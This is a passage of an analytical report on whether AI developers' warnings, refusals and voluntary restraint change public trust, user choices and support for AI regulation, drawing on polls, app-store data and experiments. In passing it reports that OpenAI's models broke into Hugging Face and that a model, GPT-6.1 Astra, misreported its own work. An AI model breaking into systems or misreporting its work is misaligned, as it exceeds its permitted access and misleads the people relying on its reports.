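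Even if Anthropic's better reputation is real, caution about its models is only one possible reason for it. Early in 2026 the company refused to lift safeguards that stopped the US government from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The refusal was costly, and many people agreed with it. ITIF (2026) found in a February poll that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, while 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access. Digiday (2026) reports that after the refusal the analytics firm Pulsar scored Anthropic at 63.9 out of 100 and OpenAI, which signed the deal, at 49.3. People who admired Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon may have had no view on whether its models were dangerous.

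Customers may also simply like the product. *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports a net satisfaction score of 59.3 for Claude among current and former US users between February and July, compared with 53.5 for ChatGPT.

Changes in trust over time are small. Laughlin found that in the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and 6 for Gemini, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI. That year included Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and the first weeks after it withheld Mythos Preview. Both got a lot of news coverage, but most Americans still had no opinion of Anthropic.

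A reputation for caution does not clearly help a chief executive either. Amodei did better than Sam Altman in the Veleonis survey, with a net rating of −33 against −51, but young adults in the CNBC poll distrusted Altman slightly less. Navigator Research found that 6% of Americans viewed Amodei favourably and 12% unfavourably, against 13% and 22% for Altman. Among people with an opinion, 33% were favourable to Amodei and 37% to Altman, which is roughly a tie.

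People trust Anthropic less as a judge of safety than its brand scores might suggest. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June, during a dispute between Anthropic and the government over a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The question compared the two sides of a public dispute, so it does not measure how many people trust Anthropic at all. But the result suggests that people can like a cautious company without wanting it to decide whether AI models are safe.

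Anthropic probably has a modest advantage over OpenAI among people who know it, but it is much less clear that its warnings about AI are the reason.

### September 2026 as a before-and-after test

September 2026 looks like a good test of whether caution moves opinion, because the signals were so prominent. The calls for a slowdown came on 12 September and the White House accord on the 29th. Between those dates, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online, with a margin of error of 3 points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed the news of major AI companies calling for a slowdown and better oversight. Yet 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

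The 73% figure can't show whether the appeal raised or lowered trust in the people who made it. Amodei argued in his essay that the industry needed to do more, so someone who believed all of it should have told the pollster that they were worried, and so should someone who thought he was a fraud.

A better test would compare answers to the same question before and after. Three pollsters offer such comparisons. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a March survey in which Quinnipiac had asked 1,397 adults about harm and benefit. UDN's *對AI疑慮升高？* reports that Reuters and Ipsos surveyed people again in the six days to 5 October, reaching 4,506 adults, 3,526 of them registered voters. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* compares one of the answers with a poll from August 2025. Navigator Research asked for opinions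 of AI in September and again on 1–5 October.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (published 30 September) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (to 20 September) |
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | about 62% (August 2025) | 62% (to 5 October 2026) |
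| Unfavourable view of AI (Navigator Research) | 51% (September 2026) | 45% (1–5 October) |

The first three rows show almost no change, and the 3-point rise in the second could be chance. Only the last row shows a clear change, towards a better opinion of AI just after the accord. Favourable views also rose, from 42% to 46%, so net favourability went from −9 to +1.

There are several reasons to doubt that the accord caused the rise in net favourability. In Navigator Research's October survey, 59% of respondents had heard little or nothing about President Trump's summit with the companies. Net favourability rose by 16 points among Republicans and 22 among men aged 55 and over, which looks more like a response to Trump's enthusiasm for AI than to the developers' caution about it. Sampling error is also larger for a net score than for a single percentage. With 1,000 people in each survey, chance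 alone could move net favourability by about 8 points.

A more basic difficulty is that all four questions are about AI, and none of these pollsters asked the same question about trust in developers both before and after the September events. Quinnipiac's 24% probably describes opinion after the slowdown calls but before people could react to the accord. Three weeks after the signing, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters did not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. That is consistent with no change, but a small rise or fall would have gone unnoticed.

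An earlier episode, Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview, allows a cleaner comparison because researchers surveyed the same people before and after it. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a panel in February and March and again in June and July, with 1,241 people answering both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. The survey could detect a change in opinion, since opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. But the question about AI's impact was also about the technology, not Anthropic.

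### What else was happening

Even a clear change in trust in September would have been hard to attribute to signals of caution. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. A researcher had publicly quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Data centres had become an issue in the November elections. Any of these could have lowered trust while the calls for a slowdown raised it, leaving overall trust about the same.

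Developers tend to announce precautions partly in response to incidents that have already damaged trust. A simple before-and-after comparison will therefore count the damage from the incident against the precautions, making them look less effective than they are.

Comparing people who followed the slowdown news with people who did not would help only a little, because those who follow the news closely hear more news of every kind. Navigator Research found that 71% of active news consumers were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of passive ones. If people who followed the slowdown news were less trusting, the slowdown calls might not be the reason.

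### Why a warning can lower trust

A developer's warning suggests that the developer is candid, which should raise trust, but also that the technology is dangerous, which gives people more to lose by relying on whoever controls it. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, as Mayer and colleagues define it, the perceived danger can lower trust more than the candor raises it.

The earlier example of careful and careless developers shows how. Suppose someone puts the chance that a developer is careful at 30%. They think its AI has a 1% chance of causing serious harm if it is careful and a 5% chance if it is careless. The overall risk in their eyes is

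0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 5% = 3.8%.

The developer now issues a warning. The listener finds it candid and raises the chance that it is careful to 36%, but also concludes that the technology is twice as dangerous as they had thought. The risk becomes

0.36 × 2% + 0.64 × 10% = 7.1%.

This person thinks better of the developer than before but is much less willing to leave AI development to it. A poll would show trust rising if it asked about the developer's honesty, and falling if it asked whether people were comfortable with the company developing AI.

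A stronger signal helps, but perhaps not enough to offset the warning. If the developer delayed its model and the listener's confidence rose to 72%, the risk would be 4.2%, still slightly higher than before the warning. Confidence would have to reach about 78% to bring the risk back to 3.8%. If the developer had taken the same costly precaution without persuading anyone that the technology was more dangerous, the risk would have fallen to 2.1%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that developers would gain more trust by taking precautions than by warning of danger.

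A warning can also make the developer look worse. The Blaze Media column *AI’s PR is in the toilet* cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and compares the industry to people who load a revolver for Russian roulette and ask to be trusted. Developers can answer that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. But listeners who reject that answer will think the developers' actions contradict their words, and will doubt their integrity.

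Suspicion about developers' motives also reduces the credit they get for candour. In Verasight's June survey, only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May and found that big majorities thought gaining power and replacing workers were reasons AI companies encourage people to use AI. Someone with these views may accept a developer's warning about AI but give the developer no credit for it, or may dismiss the warning as a sales pitch, which then changes neither their fear of AI nor their opinion of the developer.

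The share of voters who thought AI could get out of control was about the same in October 2026 as 14 months earlier, so there is little sign in the polls that warnings have greatly increased this fear. Predictions about jobs may have had more effect. Axios attributes part of Americans' apprehension to AI executives' own forecasts of disruption at work. This is plausible, because people can picture losing a job more easily than a rogue AI system, but the reputation poll behind the article did not test it.

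Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* reports that 44% of respondents said safety guardrails would increase their trust, more than chose any other measure. This fits the idea that protections help more than warnings. But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and few would tell a pollster that guardrails make no difference to them.

An experiment could separate the effects. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a real warning from a named developer, an account of a precaution it had taken, or a neutral announcement from the same company. Everyone would then rate how dangerous AI is, how honest the developer is and how willing they are to rely on it. Because the assignment would be random, rogue agents and elections could not explain a difference between the groups.

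None of the polls described here tested a developer's warning in this way, although pollsters know the method. Verasight asked about a plan for public ownership of AI companies and randomly varied whether the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the plan's source. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. Researchers would need about 1,200 people in each of the three groups, or 3,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in trust from 24% to 29%. The Reuters/Ipsos survey in October had more respondents than that.

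## Whether users act on signals of caution

Americans have quickly adopted AI chatbots but have not come to trust the companies that make them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew Research Center surveys from 2024 and 2026, and the Quinnipiac University Poll makes a similar comparison over a shorter period.

| Source | Use of AI | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, 2024 to 2026 | Use chatbots: 33% to 49% | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: 59% both times |
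| Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025 to March 2026 | Have used AI for research: 37% to 51% | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time: about 21% both times |

Pew changed its question about use between the two surveys, so the true rise may be slightly different. But many people must be using chatbots while doubting the companies. Since 49% and 59% add up to 108%, at least 8% of adults do both. If use and doubt were unrelated, the figure would be 29%.

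The contrast between rising use and falling trust is sharpest among adults under 30. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of this group who used AI in their personal lives rose from 54% in April 2025 to 73% that November. Gallup found that the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

These figures conflict only if people need to trust a company before they use its product. In NORC's November survey, 80% of people who used AI daily had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. Familiarity may build this trust, as NORC suggests, but people who distrust AI's answers also have less reason to start using it. These percentages measure trust in AI's answers, not in the companies that develop it.

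Rising use is therefore weak evidence of what people think of a developer's caution. A choice between two similar products is better evidence, and many people made such a choice in early 2026.

### ChatGPT, Claude and the Pentagon

On Friday 27 February 2026, news spread that Anthropic would not drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI finalised its own deal with the Pentagon late that day, and the backlash began on Saturday.

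This sequence helps to separate interest in Anthropic from rejection of OpenAI. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a post for the app-data company Sensor Tower, reports that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. ChatGPT's downloads also rose on Friday, by 14%, then fell 13% on Saturday. Some people apparently downloaded Claude to reward Anthropic, or just out of curiosity, before they had any new reason to avoid OpenAI. The move away from ChatGPT began only with OpenAI's own deal.

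US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, the most quoted figure from that weekend, but this covers only a single day's change. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous month. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on the Saturday, the day Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by about a quarter on each of the first two days, so some of the newcomers were willing to pay.

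But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's to begin with, so Claude's would have doubled if one in 60 ChatGPT users had switched. Lee estimates that ChatGPT had only about 2% fewer daily US users that weekend than the week before.

Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March and that ChatGPT has led every day since, although by much less than before. Uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked later, in the week of 9–15 March. By May, ChatGPT had a billion monthly users, more than ever.

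Claude also kept growing, and its share of the US audience for AI assistants rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* describes an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers, which found record numbers paying for Claude in March. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that the number had risen 75% since January. Many who subscribed in the spring were evidently still paying in the summer, but the card data cannot show how many subscribed because of the Pentagon.

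### What else was pulling users towards Claude

Claude's popularity was already rising before the refusal. It climbed about 100 places in Apple's US App Store before the decisive weekend, from 124th on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February, though the last places are the hardest to gain. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise in new subscribers from late January through February. The quarrel was in the news for part of that time, but EMARKETER also credits new products and viral marketing.

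Advertising is another possible explanation. Huang reports that Anthropic's US advertising spending in the first quarter was almost 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and OpenAI's was about nine times. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing what another chatbot remembered about a user, which made switching easier.

Someone who deleted ChatGPT on 28 February may have been protesting against the Trump administration without having any view on AI safety. The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* traces a boycott of ChatGPT to early February, before the Pentagon deal. The boycott's organisers objected to $25 million in political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. But approval of Anthropic did reach beyond the left. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a fellow at the libertarian Cato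 Institute praising the company.

Younger people also hold strong views on the subject of the dispute. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that 51% of adults opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. Among the youngest adults, 69% were opposed. Because they are also heavy users of chatbots, OpenAI's customers probably disliked the deal more than the country as a whole did.

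None of these explanations accounts well for the timing of the uninstalls, which almost quadrupled within a day of OpenAI's announcement. The deal very probably caused most of that surge. Claude's growth from March to June is much harder to attribute to the refusal, because the new features, the advertising and the extra publicity also contributed to it.

### Why a refusal differs from a warning

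Anthropic lost a customer because of its refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, values the lost contract at up to $200 million, and the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. The public could see the loss for itself because OpenAI took the work. A company can warn that AI may be catastrophic without making this kind of sacrifice.

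Replacing the contract's $200 million would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying for a year, since most chose the $20-a-month plan. Outside estimates of Claude's consumer users ranged from 18 to 30 million. If 13% of them paid, the rate given in Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026), Claude had between 2.3 and 3.9 million paying consumers. If that number had grown by 75% since January, between 1 and 1.7 million were new. To replace the revenue, at least half of these would have had to subscribe because of the refusal. This estimate is very rough because its inputs come from different firms and months, and one covers only the United States. But it suggests that the refusal was expensive even after a great deal of free publicity, which Anthropic could not have counted on in advance.

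Users could also act on the refusal easily, because the two companies had just made opposite choices about the same contract and switching apps took only a few minutes. But in September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development on the same day, so users who admired the appeal had no obvious company to leave.

Anthropic's refusal was only partly about caution. It argued that AI was not yet ready to run fully autonomous weapons safely, which is a claim about the technology's risks. But its objection to mass surveillance was about how a government should use AI that works. People who switched because of the surveillance objection might not switch to a developer that delayed a model after a worrying test.

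### When concern becomes a purchase

Retail experiments give cleaner evidence on ethical buying, because researchers can control what shoppers see. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested labels on the two best-selling fair-trade coffees in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. Farmers had received a guaranteed minimum price for these coffees. Each store's bins carried a fair-trade label for four weeks and a placebo label, which was the same size and colour but only named the brand, for another four. The researchers randomly chose which label each store displayed first. This design let them compare each store with itself and rule out the possibility that shoppers respond to any new label.

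Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the fair-trade label. The researchers then raised the price of both by $1 a pound, with a sign linking the increase to fair trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, normally $11.99, held steady, although the estimate is also consistent with a fall of about 13%. Sales of the cheaper one, normally $10.99, fell by 30%. Past promotions suggested that sales of an unlabelled coffee would fall by about a third after such an increase, so the label did almost nothing to retain buyers of the cheaper coffee.

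Survey answers are a poor guide to this behaviour. In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair-trade coffee. A few years later, fair-trade coffee had just over 3% of the retail market. Some of that gap must reflect what shops stocked, but people also like to give answers that make them look good. An earlier experiment by Hiscox and Smyth, *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, found that labels about working conditions raised sales in a New York store. Its design could not fully separate the label's effect from that of other differences between products, and the coffee study improved on it.

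The experiment also helps explain why caution is hard to sell. Shoppers can check a product's price before they buy it and learn its taste afterwards, but they can never observe how the farmer was paid. Economists call such a feature a credence attribute. Buyers have little reason to trust producers' claims about it unless an independent body certifies them. Most of an AI developer's safety work is also a credence attribute, because the people who use its chatbot can't observe it.

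Most chatbot users pay nothing, so they can choose a more careful developer at no extra cost. But they see no equivalent of the fair-trade label when they choose an app. News coverage served much the same purpose in the first days of March, but the usual order of downloads returned within a week. A permanent label based on independent audits might have a smaller but longer-lasting effect. If it had the same effect as the fair-trade label on coffee, it would raise a developer's sales by about 10%, and a price increase could cancel the gain.

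### What business buyers can check

Some developers earn more from businesses than from consumers. PitchBook (2026) reports that companies account for 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers each spend over $1 million a year. Buyers of that size can investigate a supplier in ways that a person choosing an app cannot.

Business customers can ask for a security certificate, which shows that an outside auditor has examined how the developer protects data. They can also read the contract before signing and negotiate whether the developer may train models on their documents or how quickly it must report a breach. These checks let a buyer inspect part of what is otherwise a credence attribute, a quality that buyers can't verify even after using the product. They don't show whether the developer would stop training a dangerous model, so businesses, like consumers, have to rely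 on reputation for that.

A business also has a selfish reason to value some kinds of caution. If a developer holds back a model that misreports its own work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers avoid errors that would have cost them money. Precautions against a catastrophe benefit everyone, including companies that bought from a cheaper, less careful rival. Business buyers should therefore reward the first kind of caution more readily than the second.

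Users' actual behavior is harder to establish. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a firm that handles business spending, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026. Ramp's data record which suppliers companies pay, not why they chose them, so they can't show whether the Pentagon dispute two months earlier or Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview that same month contributed. Axios' account focuses mainly on worries about cost. One consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and a chief executive warned that companies were increasingly likely to switch to cheaper models.

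Large customers also leave more slowly than app users. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's existing business customers increase their spending by at least 40% a year, and attributes their loyalty partly to contracts. A firm that has built its software around one model cannot replace it quickly, even if it dislikes the supplier's conduct.

### How large a response would discipline a developer

Users discipline a developer when the profit they take away exceeds what it gains by being careless:

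share of customers who leave × years they stay away × yearly profit from all customers > gain from carelessness

Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year from consumers and could gain $200 million from a contract that many of them dislike. Losing 4% of its customers for a year would wipe out the gain, and so would losing 48% for a month. If the developer could instead gain $5 billion by releasing a risky model ahead of a rival, every customer would have to leave for a year to wipe out the gain. Users can only respond to careless acts they find out about, so if some stayed secret, the losses from the others would need to be larger still.

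These figures are invented, but they give a sense of scale. Even if everyone behind the 2% dip in ChatGPT's daily US users had stayed away for a year, the loss would have been only half of what the first case requires. The dip was also far smaller than the fall in Shell's German petrol sales in 1995 before the company gave in. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI loses far less money when a free user leaves than when a subscriber does, and the people angry enough to delete the app may have been more likely than others to be paying for it.

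OpenAI nevertheless responded within days. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman admitted the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to make clear that its AI should not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. Uninstalls still peaked the following week. The timing does not prove that the uninstalls prompted this response, but on 3 March OpenAI could not know how many users would eventually leave, and a company that fears a much larger loss may make concessions before it happens.

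Consumers have less power over a developer that sells mainly to businesses. If a quarter of Anthropic's consumers left for a year, it would lose about 5% of its revenue. Its 1,000 largest customers together spend at least $1 billion a year, as much as 4.2 million people on the $20-a-month plan. That is probably more than the number of consumers who paid for Claude in the spring of 2026.

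## Whether voluntary restraint weakens demand for law

Customers can only punish the developers they buy from, but voters can support a law that binds every developer. Companies therefore have a reason to hope that their precautions will satisfy the public. News of voluntary action could reduce support for legal regulation, which is called crowding out, or increase it, which is called crowding in. Someone who reads that AI companies have agreed to outside audits may conclude that the problem is being dealt with, or that a problem even the companies admit must be serious enough for a law. Egorov and Harstad's theory, in which firms restrain themselves to delay regulation, leaves out voters, so it does not predict which effect is more likely.

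Researchers have tested whether voluntary restraint weakens demand for law in experiments on insecticides, plastic waste and other environmental and consumer issues, but none of these experiments is about AI. The evidence on AI comes from surveys, which can show that opinions are correlated but not that news of voluntary action caused them.

### Voluntary action on the environment

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The researchers suspected that firms could use modest voluntary measures to head off stricter law. They tested this on three groups that demand environmental rules: activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, 1,708 citizens, and government officials. They later ran a follow-up with a second sample of officials. The rules were strict, such as a ban on all plastic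 packaging for food and drink, or on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees.

The researchers varied how many companies joined the voluntary programmes and how much each company had to do. A broad programme includes every company in the industry, and a narrow one includes only half. If the proposed law were a complete ban on an insecticide, for example, companies in a deep programme might give up most of its uses and those in a shallow programme only a few.

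Without any voluntary programme, citizens' average support for the laws was 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. It fell by 10 to 11 points when all firms joined a programme, but by only 2 to 3 when half of them did. Officials' support started lower, at 39. When all firms joined, it fell by 11 points if the programme was deep and by 9 if it was shallow.

A fall in support can be reasonable. Suppose a law would prevent harm worth 100 and cost 70 to comply with. If companies voluntarily remove 60 of the harm, the law can prevent only the remaining 40, and a sensible person would stop supporting it. If they remove only 10, the law still prevents 90 and is worth having. People who reasoned like this would react very differently to deep and shallow programmes, but a shallow programme reduced the officials' support about four-fifths as much as a deep one. The officials seem to have responded more to the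 whole industry joining than to how much it had promised.

A company that wanted only to avoid a law would look for a measure so undemanding that every rival could accept it. This is awkward for people who think voluntary commitments are a useful basis for governance.

But such a company would need nearly all its rivals to join. In the follow-up, officials' support for a law fell by 13 points when participation was 100%, but by only 8 when it was 95%. If the effect had been proportional to participation, the drop at 95% would have been more than 12 points. One explanation is that a single holdout makes a law easier to argue for, because supporters can name a company that will behave badly without it.

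Malhotra and colleagues also combined the three groups into a single measure of political demand, in which each group counts according to its power:

demand for the law = (activists' weight × their support) + (citizens' weight × their support) + (officials' weight × their support)

The weights add up to 1, so if all three groups are equally powerful, demand is the average of their support. Without a voluntary programme, activists' support was 72 and demand was (72 + 50 + 39) ÷ 3, or about 54. After broad, deep action, demand is about 40. For the average to fall that far, activists' support must have dropped by about 20 points, more than either other group's support did.

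Nobody knows the true weights, but total demand falls by between 10 and about 20 points whatever they are, because every group's support fell by an amount in that range. The weights matter more for the starting point. If only officials' opinions counted, demand would be just 39 before the companies did anything.

### Why other experiments found little crowding out

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of how people react when companies announce changes to a politically contested practice. They found that these announcements can increase support for a law requiring the same change, though the effect depended on people's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe an earlier finding of this kind as a moderate rise in support that was largest among conservatives. Conservatives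 may be more willing to accept a rule once a business has shown that it is workable. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could cite companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

Kim and colleagues then ran two larger experiments of their own, with more than 2,800 Americans in total. They preregistered both, meaning they published their plans before collecting data and so could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

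The first experiment was about Coca-Cola and bottle bills, laws that add a refundable deposit to the price of a plastic bottle. The researchers randomly chose which participants read about the company's pledges on plastic waste. They also told some participants that Coca-Cola had supported such a bill, told others that it had opposed one, and told the rest nothing about its position. Both statements were true, because the company has supported bottle bills in some places and opposed them in others.

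News of the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. It improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morals and credibility, but this did not make the company noticeably more persuasive when it took a side on the bill. A reputation for caution might likewise give an AI developer little extra influence over voters. Kim and colleagues point out that their studies provide little evidence about a company's credibility when it lobbies regulators directly.

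In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make opinions as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have fixed views on this obscure subject, and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out there. Participants read about Walmart's real efforts to reduce the harm, along with praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth to make those efforts more believable. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel embarrassed to oppose it. The laws in question were a complete ban, a ban for lawns and gardens, and a labelling requirement.

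Support for regulation rose slightly. Support for the laws was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart's efforts than among people who had not. When the researchers compared the same people's answers before and after reading, the rise was about 5 points.

The participants' other answers suggest that the effect was small because two beliefs partly offset each other. Those who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to fight the laws, and people who thought this tended to support the laws more. But they also thought the insecticide problem was already being fixed, and people who thought that tended to support the laws less.

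Whether voluntary restraint raises or lowers support for a law could depend on how many companies take part. To use invented numbers, if news of one company's efforts adds 6 points of support because people expect less resistance to a law, and takes away 3 because a little less remains to be done, support rises by 3 points. If the whole industry joins, people might expect even less resistance, which adds 8 points, but the problem looks almost solved, which takes away 18, so support falls by 10.

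This would reconcile most of the results. Walmart and Coca-Cola each acted alone, and Malhotra and colleagues found that support for regulation fell by only 2 to 3 points when half an industry joined.

It doesn't explain everything, because Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of industry-wide action and found no significant effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, compared with 10 to 11 among citizens in the original study. The weak result probably isn't due to participants trying to sound consistent when asked for their views both with and without the voluntary action. In the Walmart study, Kim and colleagues found a bigger effect when they compared the same people's answers than when they compared different people's.

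Public expectations may have changed in the years between the two experiments. Corporate pledges became so common that many people may already assume companies are doing something, and so learn little from news of another pledge. The original experiment may also have overestimated the effect, as first studies often do. A fall of 10 to 11 points is therefore best treated as the top of the plausible range for the public. A fall of 2 points and no change are about equally consistent with the evidence.

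Kim and colleagues studied only the general public, so there is less reason to lower the estimate for officials and activists. The figures for those two groups come only from Malhotra and colleagues.

### Trust in AI companies and support for regulation

If voluntary action reduced demand for AI regulation by making people trust AI companies, people who trust the companies should already want less regulation. Two surveys had conflicting results on whether they do.

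Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. They measured trust in AI companies with three questions: how much people trust the companies, whether the makers of large language models put safety before profit, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. They measured support for slowing AI by averaging three answers about public campaigns and government rules. The questions on bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI.

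The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. The first figure in each cell is adjusted for demographics and the other kinds of trust. The second is also adjusted for how risky people think AI is.

| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
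|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27, then −0.14 | −0.11, then no clear link |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37, then −0.18 | −0.39, then −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23, then +0.16 | +0.20, then +0.12 |
| Perceived risk of AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |

People who trust AI companies are less inclined to slow them down, but perceived risk matters much more. The smaller estimate for trust, −0.14, is closer to its true effect if being relaxed about AI leads people both to trust the companies and to oppose restrictions. The larger estimate is closer if trusting the companies makes people relaxed. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right, and people who dislike restrictions for other reasons may also persuade themselves to trust the companies.

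Trust is only modestly related to support for slowing AI. An increase of one standard deviation in trust goes with a fall of 0.2 to 0.4 points in that support, on a scale of 1 to 7. A shift of one standard deviation would be a very large change in public opinion, and signals of caution have moved trust very little so far. If a developer's precautions raised trust by a tenth of a standard deviation, support for slowing AI would fall by at most 0.04 points. Voluntary action would therefore have to reduce demand for law mainly in some other way, such as making the problem look solved.

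Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation after allowing for perceived risk, age, education and several other factors. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They measured support by asking whether AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.3 overall and 5.4 among Americans. They had not planned the analysis of trust in advance, so it is exploratory.

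The questions in the two studies differed. Someone can agree that AI "requires regulation" and still oppose a policy of slowing it down. "Regulation" in the seven-country survey could also mean rules that companies write for themselves, because later in the survey the word referred to proposals developed by technology firms. A person who trusts the companies could therefore agree that AI needs regulation and want the companies to provide it.

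That later part was an experiment in which each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international). People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but preferred government authors to technology firms by only about 3 points. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government, but still slightly preferred it on average.

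People who trust technology companies seem to want rules about as much as others do, but to care less whether a government writes them. So although trust isn't linked to general support for rules, the finding still fits the worry that voluntary restraint weakens demand for law. Even if the public wants rules, a company that hopes to avoid binding law only needs people to be content with the ones it sets itself.

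The experiment also suggests that many people might be content with safety rules written by firms, because most apparently care more about what the rules are for than about who writes them. If the preferences for safety and for government add up, which is roughly consistent with the data, people would choose a safety plan written by firms over an innovation plan written by government about 9 percentage points more often.

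But the experiment did not describe how anyone would enforce the rules, and people may assume that a proposal called "regulation" is binding. Participants' preference for government was also 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of comparisons than in the first, which implies that they had almost no preference at first and formed one as they thought about it. A preference formed this easily could also change, especially once politicians and companies start arguing about a real proposal.

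People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred rules written by governments, while those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private rules more readily where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

### Polls on required and voluntary rules

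When pollsters ask Americans directly, most choose required rules over voluntary ones. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. It also found that 62% preferred safety standards led by government and 24% preferred standards led by companies.

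The institute that ran this poll publishes polls to influence policy, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny. It recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, then weighted the answers to match the electorate. It did publish the full wording and try several versions of the question. Support for oversight ranged from 59% for national-security tests of the most capable models to 78% when the alternative was no regulation. Wording alone can therefore change the result by 19 points, more than voluntary action changed ordinary citizens' support in any of the experiments.

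Only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required review, compared with 65% of all voters. The younger voters were also less worried about AI, which fits Bullock and colleagues' finding that perceived risk predicts support for restrictions better than trust does. Trust in AI companies probably does not explain the difference, since other surveys found very little of it among young adults.

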